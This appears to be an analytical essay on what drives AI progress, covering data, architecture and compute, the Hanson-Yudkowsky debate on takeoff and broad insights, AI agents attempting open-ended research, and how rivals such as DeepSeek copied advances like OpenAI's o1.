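GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019. A small program called nanochat now matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of six, better learning algorithms for a factor of five, fitting the program to the machine for a factor of 2.5, and better data for a factor of eight. GPT-2 learned from pages that people had linked to on Reddit, while nanochat uses a carefully selected collection of educational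 pages.

On a logarithmic scale, data makes up about a third of the 600, or 45% if hardware is left out. But Byrnes, who says he is no expert, chose the four numbers to multiply to the known total. With these numbers the data account fits the case, but many other splits would fit it too.

Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining Progress Is Mostly Data*, took one published model recipe and one public collection of text for each year from 2019 to 2025, trained models on the combinations, and tested them on ten sets of fairly easy questions. With 10¹⁹ operations, the newest text gave a 12.0-fold gain over the oldest, and the newest recipe gave a 3.7-fold gain over the oldest.

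They conclude that the two gains are mostly independent, because adding a text effect and a recipe effect predicts most of the variation in test scores. The gains look less independent in their compute figures. Multiplying the two gains, 12.0 and 3.7, gives about 44, but the newest recipe on the newest text improved on the oldest pair by 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. The combined gain was also much smaller than the product of the separate gains for the refinements Gundlach and colleagues tested.

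This result is compatible with the one that gave 72% of the credit to the Transformer. The Transformer can be the largest single gain since 2012 even if data is the largest gain since 2019, because each experiment leaves out the main gain the other found. Patel and Han start with GPT-2, which was already a Transformer. Gundlach and colleagues train every model on the same text and measure how well it predicts more of that text, so they account for better text only through the allowance they borrow from other papers.

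Patel and Han doubt that their own ratio would hold for the biggest models. A small network has limited capacity, so the quality of its training text matters a lot, while a huge one can train on mediocre text without much harm. Strict filtering also leaves less text, so a big model has to train on the same pages many times. They add that much work on model design kept training from breaking down as models grew and was never meant to save operations. A test on small models doesn't measure its effect on stability.

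Ho has reservations about both explanations. Some estimates still found fast progress after trying to exclude models trained on other models' output, which counts against data as the main cause. Models also improved during a recent year when training compute hardly grew, and gains that depend on rising compute cannot explain that improvement.

Patel and Han's figures support Hanson's complaint that AI systems had too little content. But trillions of tokens were of little use until there was an architecture that could absorb them, so the evidence supports his view better for the years after the Transformer than for the Transformer itself.

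All these measurements cover only pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text. Patel and Han think many of the gains of the last two years came from reinforcement learning afterwards, in which a model practises tasks such as mathematics problems and training strengthens whatever led to right answers. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning models, which are trained this way, helped about as much as using ten times more pretraining compute.

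People classify even this change differently. Millidge counts it partly as a data breakthrough, because reinforcement learning began to work once pretrained models were good enough to get some answers right by themselves. Forethought suspects that the change depends on scale for much the same reason, since training has nothing to strengthen if the model never succeeds, but knows of no experiment that measures this dependence cleanly.

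### The Bitter Lesson

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, had put forward a third position in a short 2019 essay, *The Bitter Lesson*. He argued that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that make use of computation, namely search and learning, had won in the end by a large margin.

Sutton's essay describes a pattern seen in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision. Researchers build their own knowledge of a subject into a program, which helps at first and which they find satisfying. Later the program stops improving, and the built-in knowledge may even get in the way. Then somebody overtakes it with a simpler method that can use far more compute. The underlying cause is that researchers tend to plan as if the amount of computation available to them were fixed, when it keeps getting cheaper and the amount grows over a period only a little longer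 than a typical research project.

When improvement depends on scale, a method with a better exponent wins in the long run, even if it does worse at small scales. If *b* is larger than *a*, the two curves must cross, and a researcher who compares the methods below the crossing point will pick the one that does worse at larger scales. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that some good designs may look useless at the scales where people can afford to test them.

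Sutton's lesson does not, however, explain the largest number in their table. An LSTM, like a Transformer, is a general method that learns from data, with no built-in grammar or dictionary. The lesson implies that both should beat a program full of hand-written linguistic rules. It offers little basis for choosing between them, beyond suggesting that the one better suited to parallel chips could use more compute, and researchers still had to invent the Transformer and show that it worked.

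Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the training compute of leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year. At that rate, a 352-fold increase takes about four years. Researchers who had stuck with LSTMs might therefore have matched the Transformers of 2023 in about 2027 through added compute alone, if chips could have run such large LSTMs efficiently, which is doubtful. Four years is short compared with the 70 years of AI research that Sutton describes, but the delay would be fatal to a laboratory that had to compete with Transformers in the meantime.

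The evidence on data raises another difficulty for Sutton. Choosing educational pages or paying experts to write out solutions puts human judgement into a system, as hand-written Go patterns did, but through the training data. If data produced most of the recent gains, knowledge supplied by people still matters a great deal.

Sutton could reply that this is the phase in which built-in knowledge helps. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, gives that reply some support. It claims that filtering helps small training runs but becomes harmful as compute grows, until it is best not to filter at all. This fits Patel and Han's doubts about their own result. The argument against filtering does not apply to text written to order by experts, since that text adds something the web may not contain.

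The weak point of Sutton's "The Bitter Lesson" is the phrase "in the long run". KataGo's Go-specific features made training about 2.6 times as efficient. Even if such features eventually stop mattering, a developer who leaves them out could lose this year's tournament to one who uses them.

### Google's explanation of Gemini 4 Argon

Developers rarely publish what they changed from one model to the next. In October 2026, Google DeepMind partly explained why Gemini 4 Argon had scored above the trend on the company's internal capability index. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), the company credited more compute and organizational investment.

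The improvement was large by outside measures too. Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) reports that the model scored 53 points on the Artificial Analysis index, level with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The score was 23 points above that of Google's previous model in the larger size class, then more than seven months old, and put Google back among the top three laboratories.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) assesses, among other risks, whether AI has begun to speed up its own development, and finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development. For that purpose, it is enough to say that people and computers produced the extra points. The explanation appears to favour scale and mentions no new architecture, but "organizational investment" could cover better data, a hundred small refinements or a new idea that a larger team had time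 to try.

At the end of November the laboratory's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, instead emphasized recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to design, train and debug their successors. The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026) reports that he described it as a major factor in the company's growing capabilities. The two statements can both be true if AI now does much of the refinement while compute still sets the overall pace. They could also differ because something changed over the autumn, or because one comes from a risk assessment and the other from an interview. Google could learn more by training a model with the previous Gemini's recipe and Argon's compute, then measuring how much of the rise in capability the added compute doesn't explain.

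## Whether one insight can raise ability across many tasks

An architectural insight must raise ability across many tasks to put one laboratory far ahead in most kinds of work. A new design that helps only at Go, for example, gives its owner a lead only at Go. Hanson set a high bar by asking how fast one AI system's abilities might grow, compared with those of the rest of the world, over a range of tasks about as broad as the world economy.

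A method is general if researchers can apply it to many tasks by training a new system for each, whereas a trained system is general if it can do many tasks itself. AlphaZero's method worked for Go, chess and shogi, but the network that learned chess could not play Go. The argument for a large lead depends on a general system, or on a method so easy to apply that training a new system for every task takes few resources.

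### Hanson's answer to AlphaGo Zero

Hanson granted that AlphaGo Zero was, or contained, a powerful new tool, but computer scientists already had many such tools. A short sorting program puts a million names in order faster than any person could, and linear regression, which fits a straight line to data, often predicts better than people do. Both are simple, and people use them in many fields. Yet decades of collecting such tools had not produced a machine close to human-level ability at most tasks.

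He argued that programmers solve most problems by combining many simple tools, and that their main difficulty is managing the complexity of the combination. Architecture can matter a lot inside one tool, but in a broad system it matters much less than the mass of detail. He therefore saw one more tool as very little evidence about whether some last tool would eventually complete the set. He admitted that nobody could easily prove either view wrong.

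Readers on LessWrong objected that some tools work on more tasks than others. If each new tool works on more tasks than the one before and replaces more of the hand-built detail around it, counting tools misses that trend. One reader who found Hanson more convincing said they would change their mind if AI systems kept gaining ability for years without becoming more complex.

Hanson had also compared firms with nations. A small team in one firm can work in secret, share little, and still greatly improve a product with one idea. A nation has so many such teams that no single innovation changes its total output much, and it would lose a lot by shutting out ideas from abroad. Nations therefore grow far more steadily than firms. Hanson thought an AI with near-human competence at almost every useful mental task would resemble a nation, while a Go program resembles one firm's product.

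The comparison depends on how narrow most ideas are. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a nation makes 10,000 equally important products. An idea that doubles the output of one product raises the total by 0.01%, while one that increases the output of every product by 10% raises the total by 10%, however many products there are. The effects of many narrow ideas average out in the total, but a broad idea still makes growth lumpy. The steady growth of nations suggests that sudden, very broad improvements have been rare, but it does not rule out one in the design of minds. Hanson accepted that this was the point in dispute. He asked anyone who thought AI software was unusually general and lumpy to show it with data on software projects, and he later proposed a similar approach using citations.

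### Evidence from minds and from research

In the *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky guessed that AI still needed "about ten" insights of the size of Judea Pearl's work on causality and probabilistic reasoning, and certainly not one or a thousand. He based the number on what cognitive scientists did and did not yet understand, and called this one of his more intuitive arguments. Later, when Hanson said that a box in a basement would need many powerful insights to take over the world, Yudkowsky answered that one or two might be enough.

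*Debating Yudkowsky* lists six reasons Yudkowsky gave for expecting powerful insights, with Hanson's replies. One is that people who do well at one kind of mental task tend to do well at others, which suggests that something general lies behind them all. Hanson thought that brain chemistry could produce the same pattern, or that people with different talents might tend to marry each other and pass both on. He saw little reason to believe that clever people have a design feature that others lack. An argument Yudkowsky made the same evening supports Hanson's view. If a complex piece of brain machinery needed ten genes, and each were present in half the population, only 0.5¹⁰ of people, or about 0.1%, would have all ten. Complex machinery must therefore be nearly universal, and differences between people must come from something smaller.

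Yudkowsky also pointed to the many ways human reasoning fails. In the Wason selection task, people have to check a rule about a set of cards, for example that every even-numbered card has a vowel on its back. If the cards show 4, 7, A and K, the right ones to turn over are the 4 and the K, but most people choose wrongly. Yudkowsky argued that a mind without such faults might be much better at everything. Hanson replied that any mind trades accuracy against speed and cost, and that it isn't clear how much these biases hurt people in ordinary decisions. He also argued that cheaper computing will make future minds more reliable without any new architecture.

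The invention of science seems a better example, since it sped up progress in many unrelated fields. Hanson argued that people had probably tried something similar before, in communities too small for it to work. Whether or not he is right, science required no change to anyone's brain, and people could learn it from one another, whereas Yudkowsky's scenario needs insights that existing minds cannot use without a redesign.

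His remaining reason was that people trying to build general AI concentrated on architecture and shared little content. Hanson answered that they were a small minority, and that most AI researchers collect small insights. Academics also avoid large projects that combine a lot of content, because small changes to a big system are hard to publish.

Hanson had his own reasons for thinking powerful insights are rare. Studies of innovation find that most value comes from many small improvements, and that broad improvements are rarer and usually need many small ones to support them. Older AI researchers told him that new architectures are nearly always rearrangements of old ideas. He also wrote that most successes in AI had come when hardware became cheap enough to run old methods with more computation, or when engineers combined many small contributions, as in IBM's quiz-playing program Watson.

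AlexNet was a larger version of an old design, run on faster chips, which fits the point about hardware well. The point about rearrangement has held up poorly, because the Transformer was mostly a rearrangement of existing parts and was still a powerful insight.

The two men also disagreed about how complicated a brain is. Yudkowsky argued that the plan for a brain must be simpler than Microsoft's Windows Vista, because human DNA holds only about 750 megabytes, most of it probably junk. Hanson compared a mind to New York City, which is powerful because so many people do so many particular things there. He predicted that few people would move to a better-designed city built in the desert. Both could be right, because the length of DNA limits how complicated the inherited design can be but doesn't determine how much of an adult's ability comes from learning.

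### Humans and chimpanzees

Yudkowsky's main example of a powerful general improvement was the human brain. Our ancestors separated from those of chimpanzees about five million years ago, which he considered too little time for evolution to build major new machinery. Brain scans show almost the same areas in both species, though some are larger in humans. Yet the small changes since then allowed humans to outcompete every other species. Chimpanzees have some skills that people lack, such as using a branch to collect ants, but there is no science in which greater knowledge makes them better than us.

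Hanson doubted that chimpanzees' failure as scientists says much about architecture, since people with low IQs cannot do top scientific work either. Chimpanzees also seem bright enough for many simple jobs. He thought they don't do these jobs because most animals, including clever ones, refuse to take orders.

His explanation for human success was culture. Language let people pass on what they knew more precisely, free hands and wide travel gave them more use for it, and culture brings only minor benefits until it has enough support. A simple calculation shows how such a threshold can arise. Suppose that each generation passes on a fraction *r* of its know-how, invents a fixed amount *i* from scratch, and adds further improvements equal to a fraction *g* of what it already knows. The stock of know-how, *K*, then changes from one generation to the next according to

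*K*ₙ₊₁ = (*r* + *g*)*K*ₙ + *i*.

Know-how levels off at *i*/(1 − *r* − *g*) if *r* + *g* is less than one, and grows without limit if the sum is more than one. With made-up values of 0.90 for *r* and 0.05 for *g*, know-how levels off at 20 times *i*, the amount one generation can invent from scratch. If better copying then raises *r* to 0.96, know-how grows without limit, although the next generation has only 6% more than the last.

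This agrees with another of Hanson's reasons for thinking that powerful insights are rare. He wrote that whatever first distinguished humans did not immediately allow them to support a larger population. It only made the population they could support grow faster, and he thought the same was true of farming and industry. In each case, the important change was a better way to spread innovations.

In experiments, culture accumulates more easily when people copy more accurately. Researchers have had chains of volunteers pass on and modify paper aeroplanes, baskets and solutions to puzzles. According to *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs*, the products are more likely to keep improving when people can teach or talk to one another, and in larger or partly connected groups. They can improve without people understanding why a solution works, so long as people copy the successful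 ones.

Tests on young children seem to support Hanson too. Peter McCluskey, in a comment on Yudkowsky's post about AlphaGo Zero, cited Joseph Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success*, which treats social learning as the key human advantage. In his summary, three-year-old humans do slightly worse than chimpanzees of the same age on most kinds of mental test and beat them only at social learning. McCluskey asked why, if humans have much better general intelligence, it is so hard to see at that age.

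The evidence from the best-known experiment of this kind is less clear than his question implies. *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills* describes how Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave children and apes the same tests. Children and chimpanzees did about equally well on physical problems, and the children did far better on social ones. But the children were two and a half years old and the chimpanzees were ten on average, so toddlers who could match nearly adult chimpanzees may already have had a large general advantage.

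The tests may also be too coarse to detect one. In *Old World Monkeys Compare to Apes in the Primate Cognition Test Battery*, Schmitt, Pankau and Fischer (2012) were surprised to find that 18 macaques and baboons did about as well on them as apes. Ravens have since done about as well as apes on a similar set of tests. If monkeys, ravens, apes and toddlers all get similar results on the physical problems, those problems probably don't measure whatever allows people to do physics.

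Chimpanzees have some of what culture requires. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024) found that chimpanzees could learn from others a skill they had not managed to invent. Researchers still argue about whether any other primate builds on earlier discoveries as people do. *The evolution of the concepts of ‘primate culture’ in Western science* cites a review of 50 years of potato-washing by Japanese macaques, which concluded that the macaques do this in a simple form. According to *Atypical tool and object use in wild immature chimpanzees*, the main differences are in how exactly humans imitate and how often and how fast they try, invent and spread new behaviour. Hanson's threshold needs only differences of degree like these. But a better general mind might also copy better, so these differences do not rule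 out Yudkowsky's explanation.

Part of the difference may be size. In a 2013 essay published in the same volume as *Hanson-Yudkowsky Jane Street Debate 2011*, Yudkowsky wrote that humans have roughly four times as much cortex as chimpanzees and six times as much prefrontal cortex. More of the same parts counts as scale by the definitions used here, but Yudkowsky thought most of the difference was in the algorithms. Brain growth and culture may also have driven each other. *Machiavellian strategist or cultural learner?* describes one such hypothesis for the roughly threefold growth of the brain in the human lineage over the last few million years.

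The change, whatever it was, mattered enormously, and Hanson never denied that. In 2011 he asked how many more such changes remain, since a species can start accumulating culture only once. He also asked whether Yudkowsky expected machines to have some kind of "metaculture". Yudkowsky replied that human minds had already reduced the time needed to produce new content from millions of years to hours, so another such jump was at least possible.

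Christiano, who according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* took over the gradualist side of the argument from Hanson, has a different answer. As *Continuing the takeoffs debate* explains it, his argument is that evolution was not selecting for the ability to accumulate culture, so that ability could stay low for a long time and then rise abruptly. AI developers constantly select for usefulness, so they should gain the benefits of such an ability gradually. This is a good reason to expect fewer surprises, provided that developers try every simple change that would make a system much more useful. The history of Go suggests that they sometimes don't. Anyone could have connected search and learning in a loop years before DeepMind did, though it might not have worked without DeepMind's computers.

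### Eurisko, Cyc and the internet

Hanson's last reason for thinking that architectural insights are rare came from Eurisko, a program Douglas Lenat wrote around 1980 to discover new rules of thumb, including rules for finding better rules. Yudkowsky thought its architecture was more promising than any other AI system's. But Lenat concluded from it that machines learn slowly because they know so little. He spent the following decades on Cyc, a huge collection of facts that people enter by hand in logical form, with a program that draws conclusions from them.

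In 2008 Hanson expected serious AI projects to import Cyc's knowledge, and expected machines that could use Cyc to arrive well before machines that could use ordinary human writing. Yudkowsky considered nearly all of Cyc bogus, and suggested replacing every English name in a program with a random string to see what the program could still do. A chess program would play as before. Cyc would still link the strings that replaced "engineer" and "works as", but nothing would tie them to actual engineers or work. By 2011 Hanson acknowledged that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or the wrong format.

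Language models settled this part of the argument in Yudkowsky's favour, because they learn from ordinary writing and don't need Cyc. They were also much better evidence than AlphaGo Zero that one insight can raise ability across many tasks. Developers used to build or adapt a separate system for each language task. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, could attempt a new task from a few examples in its instructions, with no further training. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, commented under Yudkowsky's post that this ordinary Transformer, given a great deal of compute, beat all sorts of specialized algorithms. It did not hold the record on many individual tasks, but he thought it was far better than any other single system at doing all of them without extra training.

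So AI systems gained ability for years with little added complexity in their design, as the LessWrong reader's test required. Most of a language model's complexity is in its billions of numbers, which it learns from human text. Without that text, a Transformer could do almost nothing. In 2011, Hanson told Yudkowsky that if the improvement to a mind consisted of a million little pieces, he would call it content, whatever Yudkowsky called it.

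Both men had described something like this at Jane Street. Hanson said that machines were so far behind people that they would somehow have to inherit what was in human heads. Yudkowsky imagined an AI that copied a lot of content from the internet because it could quickly understand and absorb what it found. Hanson was right that machines would need human knowledge, and Yudkowsky was right that a compact design could absorb it from almost every field. Any well-funded laboratory can collect most of the same public text, so a broad system built on that text doesn't by itself give one laboratory a broad lead.

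DeepMind's StarCraft II program is also evidence against discarding human knowledge, because it started by learning from human games. StarCraft II is closer to real life than Go, since players cannot see everything their opponents do.

### Scoring the 2008 predictions

The LessWrong review of 2023 sided with Yudkowsky over Hanson on Cyc. It also gave Yudkowsky a little credit for expecting AI before brain emulations, which are computer simulations of scanned human brains. Hanson had thought emulations slightly more likely to come first.

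On three other questions the reviewer preferred Hanson's position. Developers had settled on similar designs, which made it easier to reuse in one system what another had learned. An improvement to the Transformer could help with speech, images and text. Compute had also mattered far more than Yudkowsky expected. He had guessed that a mind about as capable as a human's could run on a desktop computer from 2008, or perhaps even one from 1996.

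The Transformer's wide use shows that one architectural insight can help with many tasks, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. The reviewer also counted this wide use as evidence for Hanson's view, because each improvement to the design is useful to everyone who has adopted it.

Critics questioned how much AI systems share. Developers can train one language model on another's output, but they cannot easily combine what two models have learned. Averaging the models' weights works mainly when both started from the same partly trained model. Christiano pointed out that developers mostly retrain systems from scratch, which he would have expected from Yudkowsky's view but not from Hanson's.

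Another critic disputed the verdict on compute by imagining that researchers in 2008 had been given either modern chips or the paper that introduced the Transformer. The critic thought they would have got pretty far with the paper alone. It would have helped them less than it helps researchers now, because the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with compute. But the curves of Gundlach and colleagues still show an advantage of about thirtyfold at a modest 10¹⁷ operations, a gain that few ideas provide.

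The reviewer could not decide who had been right about simple architectures. Yudkowsky has since said he argued in the debate that simple architectures would work across many domains, more so than Hanson believed. The reviewer searched the text of the debate and found only a claim that human-level AI would work across many domains, with nothing definite about how simple that AI would be.

### Tasks that a program can check

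Recent models can do many kinds of tasks, but not all equally well. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check, and on open-ended ones. Their evidence for this gap concerns AI research itself. They also expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an AI agent the main question from each of two unpublished machine-learning papers. For each question, the agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, extra computing power for experiments and full access to the web, though the answer was not online. People who had spent months on the same question then marked the agent's paper as they would a conference submission. One paper received 2 out of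 6 and the other 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed directions much like those the human researchers had taken. They then rejected their own hypotheses after tests on small or artificial datasets, and gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours. Both finished with more than half the money unspent. When automated reviewers found flaws, the agents added caveats to their findings and continued in the same direction. Repeating one of the experiments with another company's model and software produced nearly all of the same failures.

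Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an AI had written the work they were marking. In *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that they are known for a particular position on self-improving AI, and that their co-authors disagree about whether the agents lacked creativity or just got stuck on early ideas. More capable models have since come out. The experiment is good evidence of a gap in mid-2026. The researchers would have to repeat it to show that the gap is growing, and they plan to do so.

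Such a gap would limit what a broad insight is worth. Kapoor and Narayanan apply Amdahl's law, a rule from computing about speeding up only part of a job. If a fraction *s* of the work becomes *k* times faster and the rest does not change, the whole job becomes

1/(1 − *s* + *s*/*k*)

times faster. Suppose that half of a research project consists of checkable tasks, and that AI does those a hundred times faster. The project then goes only 1/(0.5 + 0.005), or about 1.98, times as fast. An insight that helped with thousands of checkable tasks would be very broad by any ordinary standard and still not quite double the pace.

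It is not clear how many insights it would take to close the gap. The agents failed in similar ways on two unrelated questions, so a single weakness, such as poor judgement about when evidence is good enough, may explain most of their failures. If so, a better way of training that judgement might improve open-ended work of every kind, as Yudkowsky would expect. But if judgement requires long experience in each field, developers will have to supply it one field at a time.

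## Why rivals copy some advances quickly and others slowly

A broad insight gives a laboratory a broad lead only until other laboratories have it too, and the time this takes has varied widely. Strong copies of AlphaGo Zero appeared within about six months, and academics came close to matching AlphaFold 2 within seven months. Google's researchers published the Transformer in 2017, but five years later Google was hurrying to catch up with OpenAI, a much smaller company that had built its products on Google's design.

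Yudkowsky had two explanations for why nobody else could just build AlphaGo Zero: Google's special chips, or DeepMind's "silo of expertise" in getting existing ideas to work. Both assume that rivals know what they want to build. But rivals sometimes underrate an idea, or don't know about it because its inventor keeps it secret. They may also know what to build but not want to give up an existing product or team.

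### Seeing what an idea is worth

In 1990 the business scholars Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal described "absorptive capacity," a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and put it to commercial use. They argued that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects. Research therefore helps a firm understand other people's discoveries as well as make its own. This means that copying costs money even when the original is public, and that a firm that stops doing research in a fast-moving field may not notice what it is missing.

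Translation engineers built the Go program PhoenixGo by copying AlphaGo Zero. They presumably knew how to train neural networks on many machines, and copying AlphaGo Zero required more of that knowledge than knowledge of Go.

Google's record with the Transformer fits less well, since no company knew more about the subject. In June 2018 OpenAI trained a Transformer to predict the next word and called it GPT. That autumn Google introduced BERT, which was trained to fill in missing words and so was good at analysing text but not at writing it. A year later Google was using BERT in its search engine, so it quickly saw what the Transformer could do for its existing business. It put less effort into scaling up a plain text predictor and making it a general product. By 2021 it had LaMDA, a model built for conversation, but it gave the public only limited demonstrations. OpenAI released ChatGPT in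 November 2022, and Google opened its own chatbot, Bard, the following March.

Until GPT-3 in 2020, there was little evidence that a bigger text predictor would become a general tool, so the common criticism that Google failed to recognize a great idea is partly hindsight. The dates of Google's actions also don't establish what its managers believed.

Some ideas look worthless even to a careful reader who can test them only on a small computer. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) gives the example of multi-query attention, which reduces a Transformer's memory use. Researchers introduced it in 2019 and tested it mainly on small models, which had memory to spare, so its value became clear only when models grew. Josephson and his colleagues also tested several improvements on a 165-million-parameter network. Three that work at any size together gave a compute-equivalent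 gain of about 3.5, while he estimates the Transformer's gain at 10 to 50 for large models.

Josephson concludes, much as Gundlach and colleagues do, that a laboratory with little compute could test a valuable advance properly and still reject it. The Transformer is a doubtful example, because in Gundlach and colleagues' curves it has a sixfold advantage over the LSTM even in tiny training runs. A small laboratory could have seen that the Transformer was better, though not how much better it would become.

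### Know-how that nobody wrote down

A laboratory that wants to copy an idea may lack tacit knowledge, the philosopher Michael Polanyi's term for what people know how to do but cannot fully put into words. In the early 1970s the sociologist Harry Collins studied British laboratories that were trying to build a new kind of gas laser. None got it working from published articles alone. Every group that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one.

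DeepMind could have published the settings missing from the AlphaGo Zero paper, so they were not tacit in this sense. Tacit knowledge in AI is more like a feel for which small experiments to trust, or for when an odd training curve means a bug. It probably delays copying less in AI than it did with lasers. A program records much of what its author did, and a rival can run it without understanding every choice, as AlexNet's rivals did with Krizhevsky's code.

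Where no code is available, people who move between labs can carry the know-how. Former OpenAI employees, several of whom had worked on GPT-3, founded Anthropic in 2021, and about two years later the company released a competing model, Claude. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) mentions similar moves from OpenAI to the French company Mistral.

Researchers also move to the leading labs, so staff moves don't necessarily help the labs that are behind. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, even after adjusting for local prices.

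### Too little compute, or too much to lose

Yudkowsky's explanation about chips is the easiest to quantify. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Zhipu AI, combined. Epoch AI considers a poorer laboratory that understands a rival's new method on the day of its release. That laboratory would still have to train a new model, which might take three months, while the leader kept improving.

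In practice the delay is longer, because the poorer lab also has to find out what works. MiniMax and Zhipu use much more of their compute for experiments than for their final training runs. If copying saved them most of the research, we would expect the final runs to use more.

Compute also affects which ideas a laboratory will try. A shortage forces developers to look for savings, and Epoch AI suggests that this makes them more willing to risk unusual designs. A failed design costs a leading laboratory far more because its training runs are many times larger, so it may prefer one it already trusts.

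Commitment to an existing product can also slow a rival down. Google earned most of its money from advertisements next to search results. A chatbot that answers a question directly gives people fewer reasons to click on those advertisements, and its mistakes would embarrass a company that people relied on for facts. OpenAI had no search business to protect. These risks explain Google's delay at least as well as a failure to see the idea's value does, and the dates fit both explanations equally well.

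Companies can also be committed to a particular contest. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI and Google competed for the best scores on reasoning tests in 2024 and 2025 while Anthropic worked on Claude as a coding agent. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did better than Claude Opus 4.5 on Cloutier and colleagues' own agent tests, but they say Claude was better to use because Anthropic had put more work into the software around the model. A rival that compared only the models would have missed this advance.

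Companies can abruptly abandon their commitments. The Chinese company Baidu had insisted on keeping its models closed, but it dropped that policy with ERNIE 4.5, citing the success of DeepSeek, which lets anyone download its models.

### What DeepSeek took from OpenAI's o1

DeepSeek's best-known model, R1, is a useful test of how much secrecy protects an advance. DeepSeek aimed to match OpenAI's o1, the first widely known reasoning model. Before answering, a reasoning model writes a chain of thought, a long series of intermediate steps in which it can check its work and start again.

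OpenAI released a preview of o1 on 12 September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) gives results on AIME, a mathematics exam for the strongest American high-school students. With one attempt per problem, GPT-4o solved 9% of the problems, the preview 45% and the full o1 74%.

OpenAI disclosed that it had used reinforcement learning to improve the model's chain of thought, and that results kept improving with more training and more time to think. It did not publish the algorithm, the training problems or the size of the model. It also showed users a summary instead of the raw chains of thought, for reasons including user experience, the option of monitoring the model's reasoning, and "competitive advantage".

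DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025, 130 days after the preview, and published both the model and an account of its training. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, began with DeepSeek-V3-Base, a language model that had so far learned only to predict text. They first trained an experimental version called R1-Zero by repeating four steps:

1. The model writes 16 answers to the same question, each with its own chain of thought.
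2. A program checks each final answer against the known solution, or runs the code that the model wrote. It gives a reward for a correct result and another for following the required format.
3. The program compares each answer's reward with those of the other 15.
4. Training makes the better answers more likely and the worse ones less likely.

For an answer with reward *r*, the comparison in the third step is

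*A* = (*r* − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

Suppose every answer follows the format and four of the 16 are correct. If a correct answer counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then gets +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If only one answer were correct, it would get +3.87, so a rare success has a bigger influence. If all 16 were wrong, they would have the same reward and the model would learn nothing from that question.

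R1-Zero trained for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions and answered each question about 16 times, for a total of about 5.3 million answers. Its score on AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Nobody had shown it how to reason, but its chains of thought grew longer and it began to go back over its work. It also mixed English and Chinese in ways that were hard to read. For R1, DeepSeek added a few thousand readable examples and further rounds of training, and R1 scored 79.8%.

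DeepSeek certainly learned from OpenAI that reasoning models could be built. Epoch AI compares this to the four-minute mile. Once someone has succeeded, others know the effort is worthwhile and put far more into it. OpenAI had also named the general methods, reinforcement learning and long chains of thought, and several other labs released reasoning models within months.

DeepSeek's researchers had published their own algorithm, which compares answers within a group, in early 2024, before o1 appeared. It takes less computation than a standard method that needs a second large network to score the answers. They also found that they could skip the usual first stage, training a model to imitate reasoning written by people. Nobody outside OpenAI knows whether o1 was trained this way, so DeepSeek may have rediscovered OpenAI's method or found a different one that works about as well.

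It is disputed whether DeepSeek also trained R1 on answers written by OpenAI's models. In January 2025 the press reported that OpenAI's researchers suspected it had. Nolan (2025) wrote in Fortune that o1's visible step-by-step answers might have been enough to help train a rival, even though OpenAI hid the raw reasoning, but that without DeepSeek's internal data OpenAI would find it hard to prove DeepSeek had used them.

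When the journal *Nature* reviewed the R1 paper, DeepSeek's researchers told the referees that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models, according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. Guo and colleagues do say that the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but that DeepSeek had not included them on purpose.

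Lewis Tunstall, one of the referees, was not completely sure, but he thought other laboratories' attempts to repeat the work showed that DeepSeek's recipe was probably good enough without OpenAI's answers. That seems the best reading of the evidence, because R1-Zero's method needs questions with known answers but no examples of reasoning. DeepSeek has not released its training data, however, so outsiders cannot tell whether it used OpenAI's answers anyway.

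Scientific American reports that the extra training for R1 cost $294,000, on top of about $6 million for the base model. A laboratory that already had a strong base model could therefore add reasoning for about 5% more, but one without a base model could have done very little with the recipe. This is a form of absorptive capacity that Cohen and Levinthal did not have in mind, because the prior knowledge was in the model as well as in the staff.

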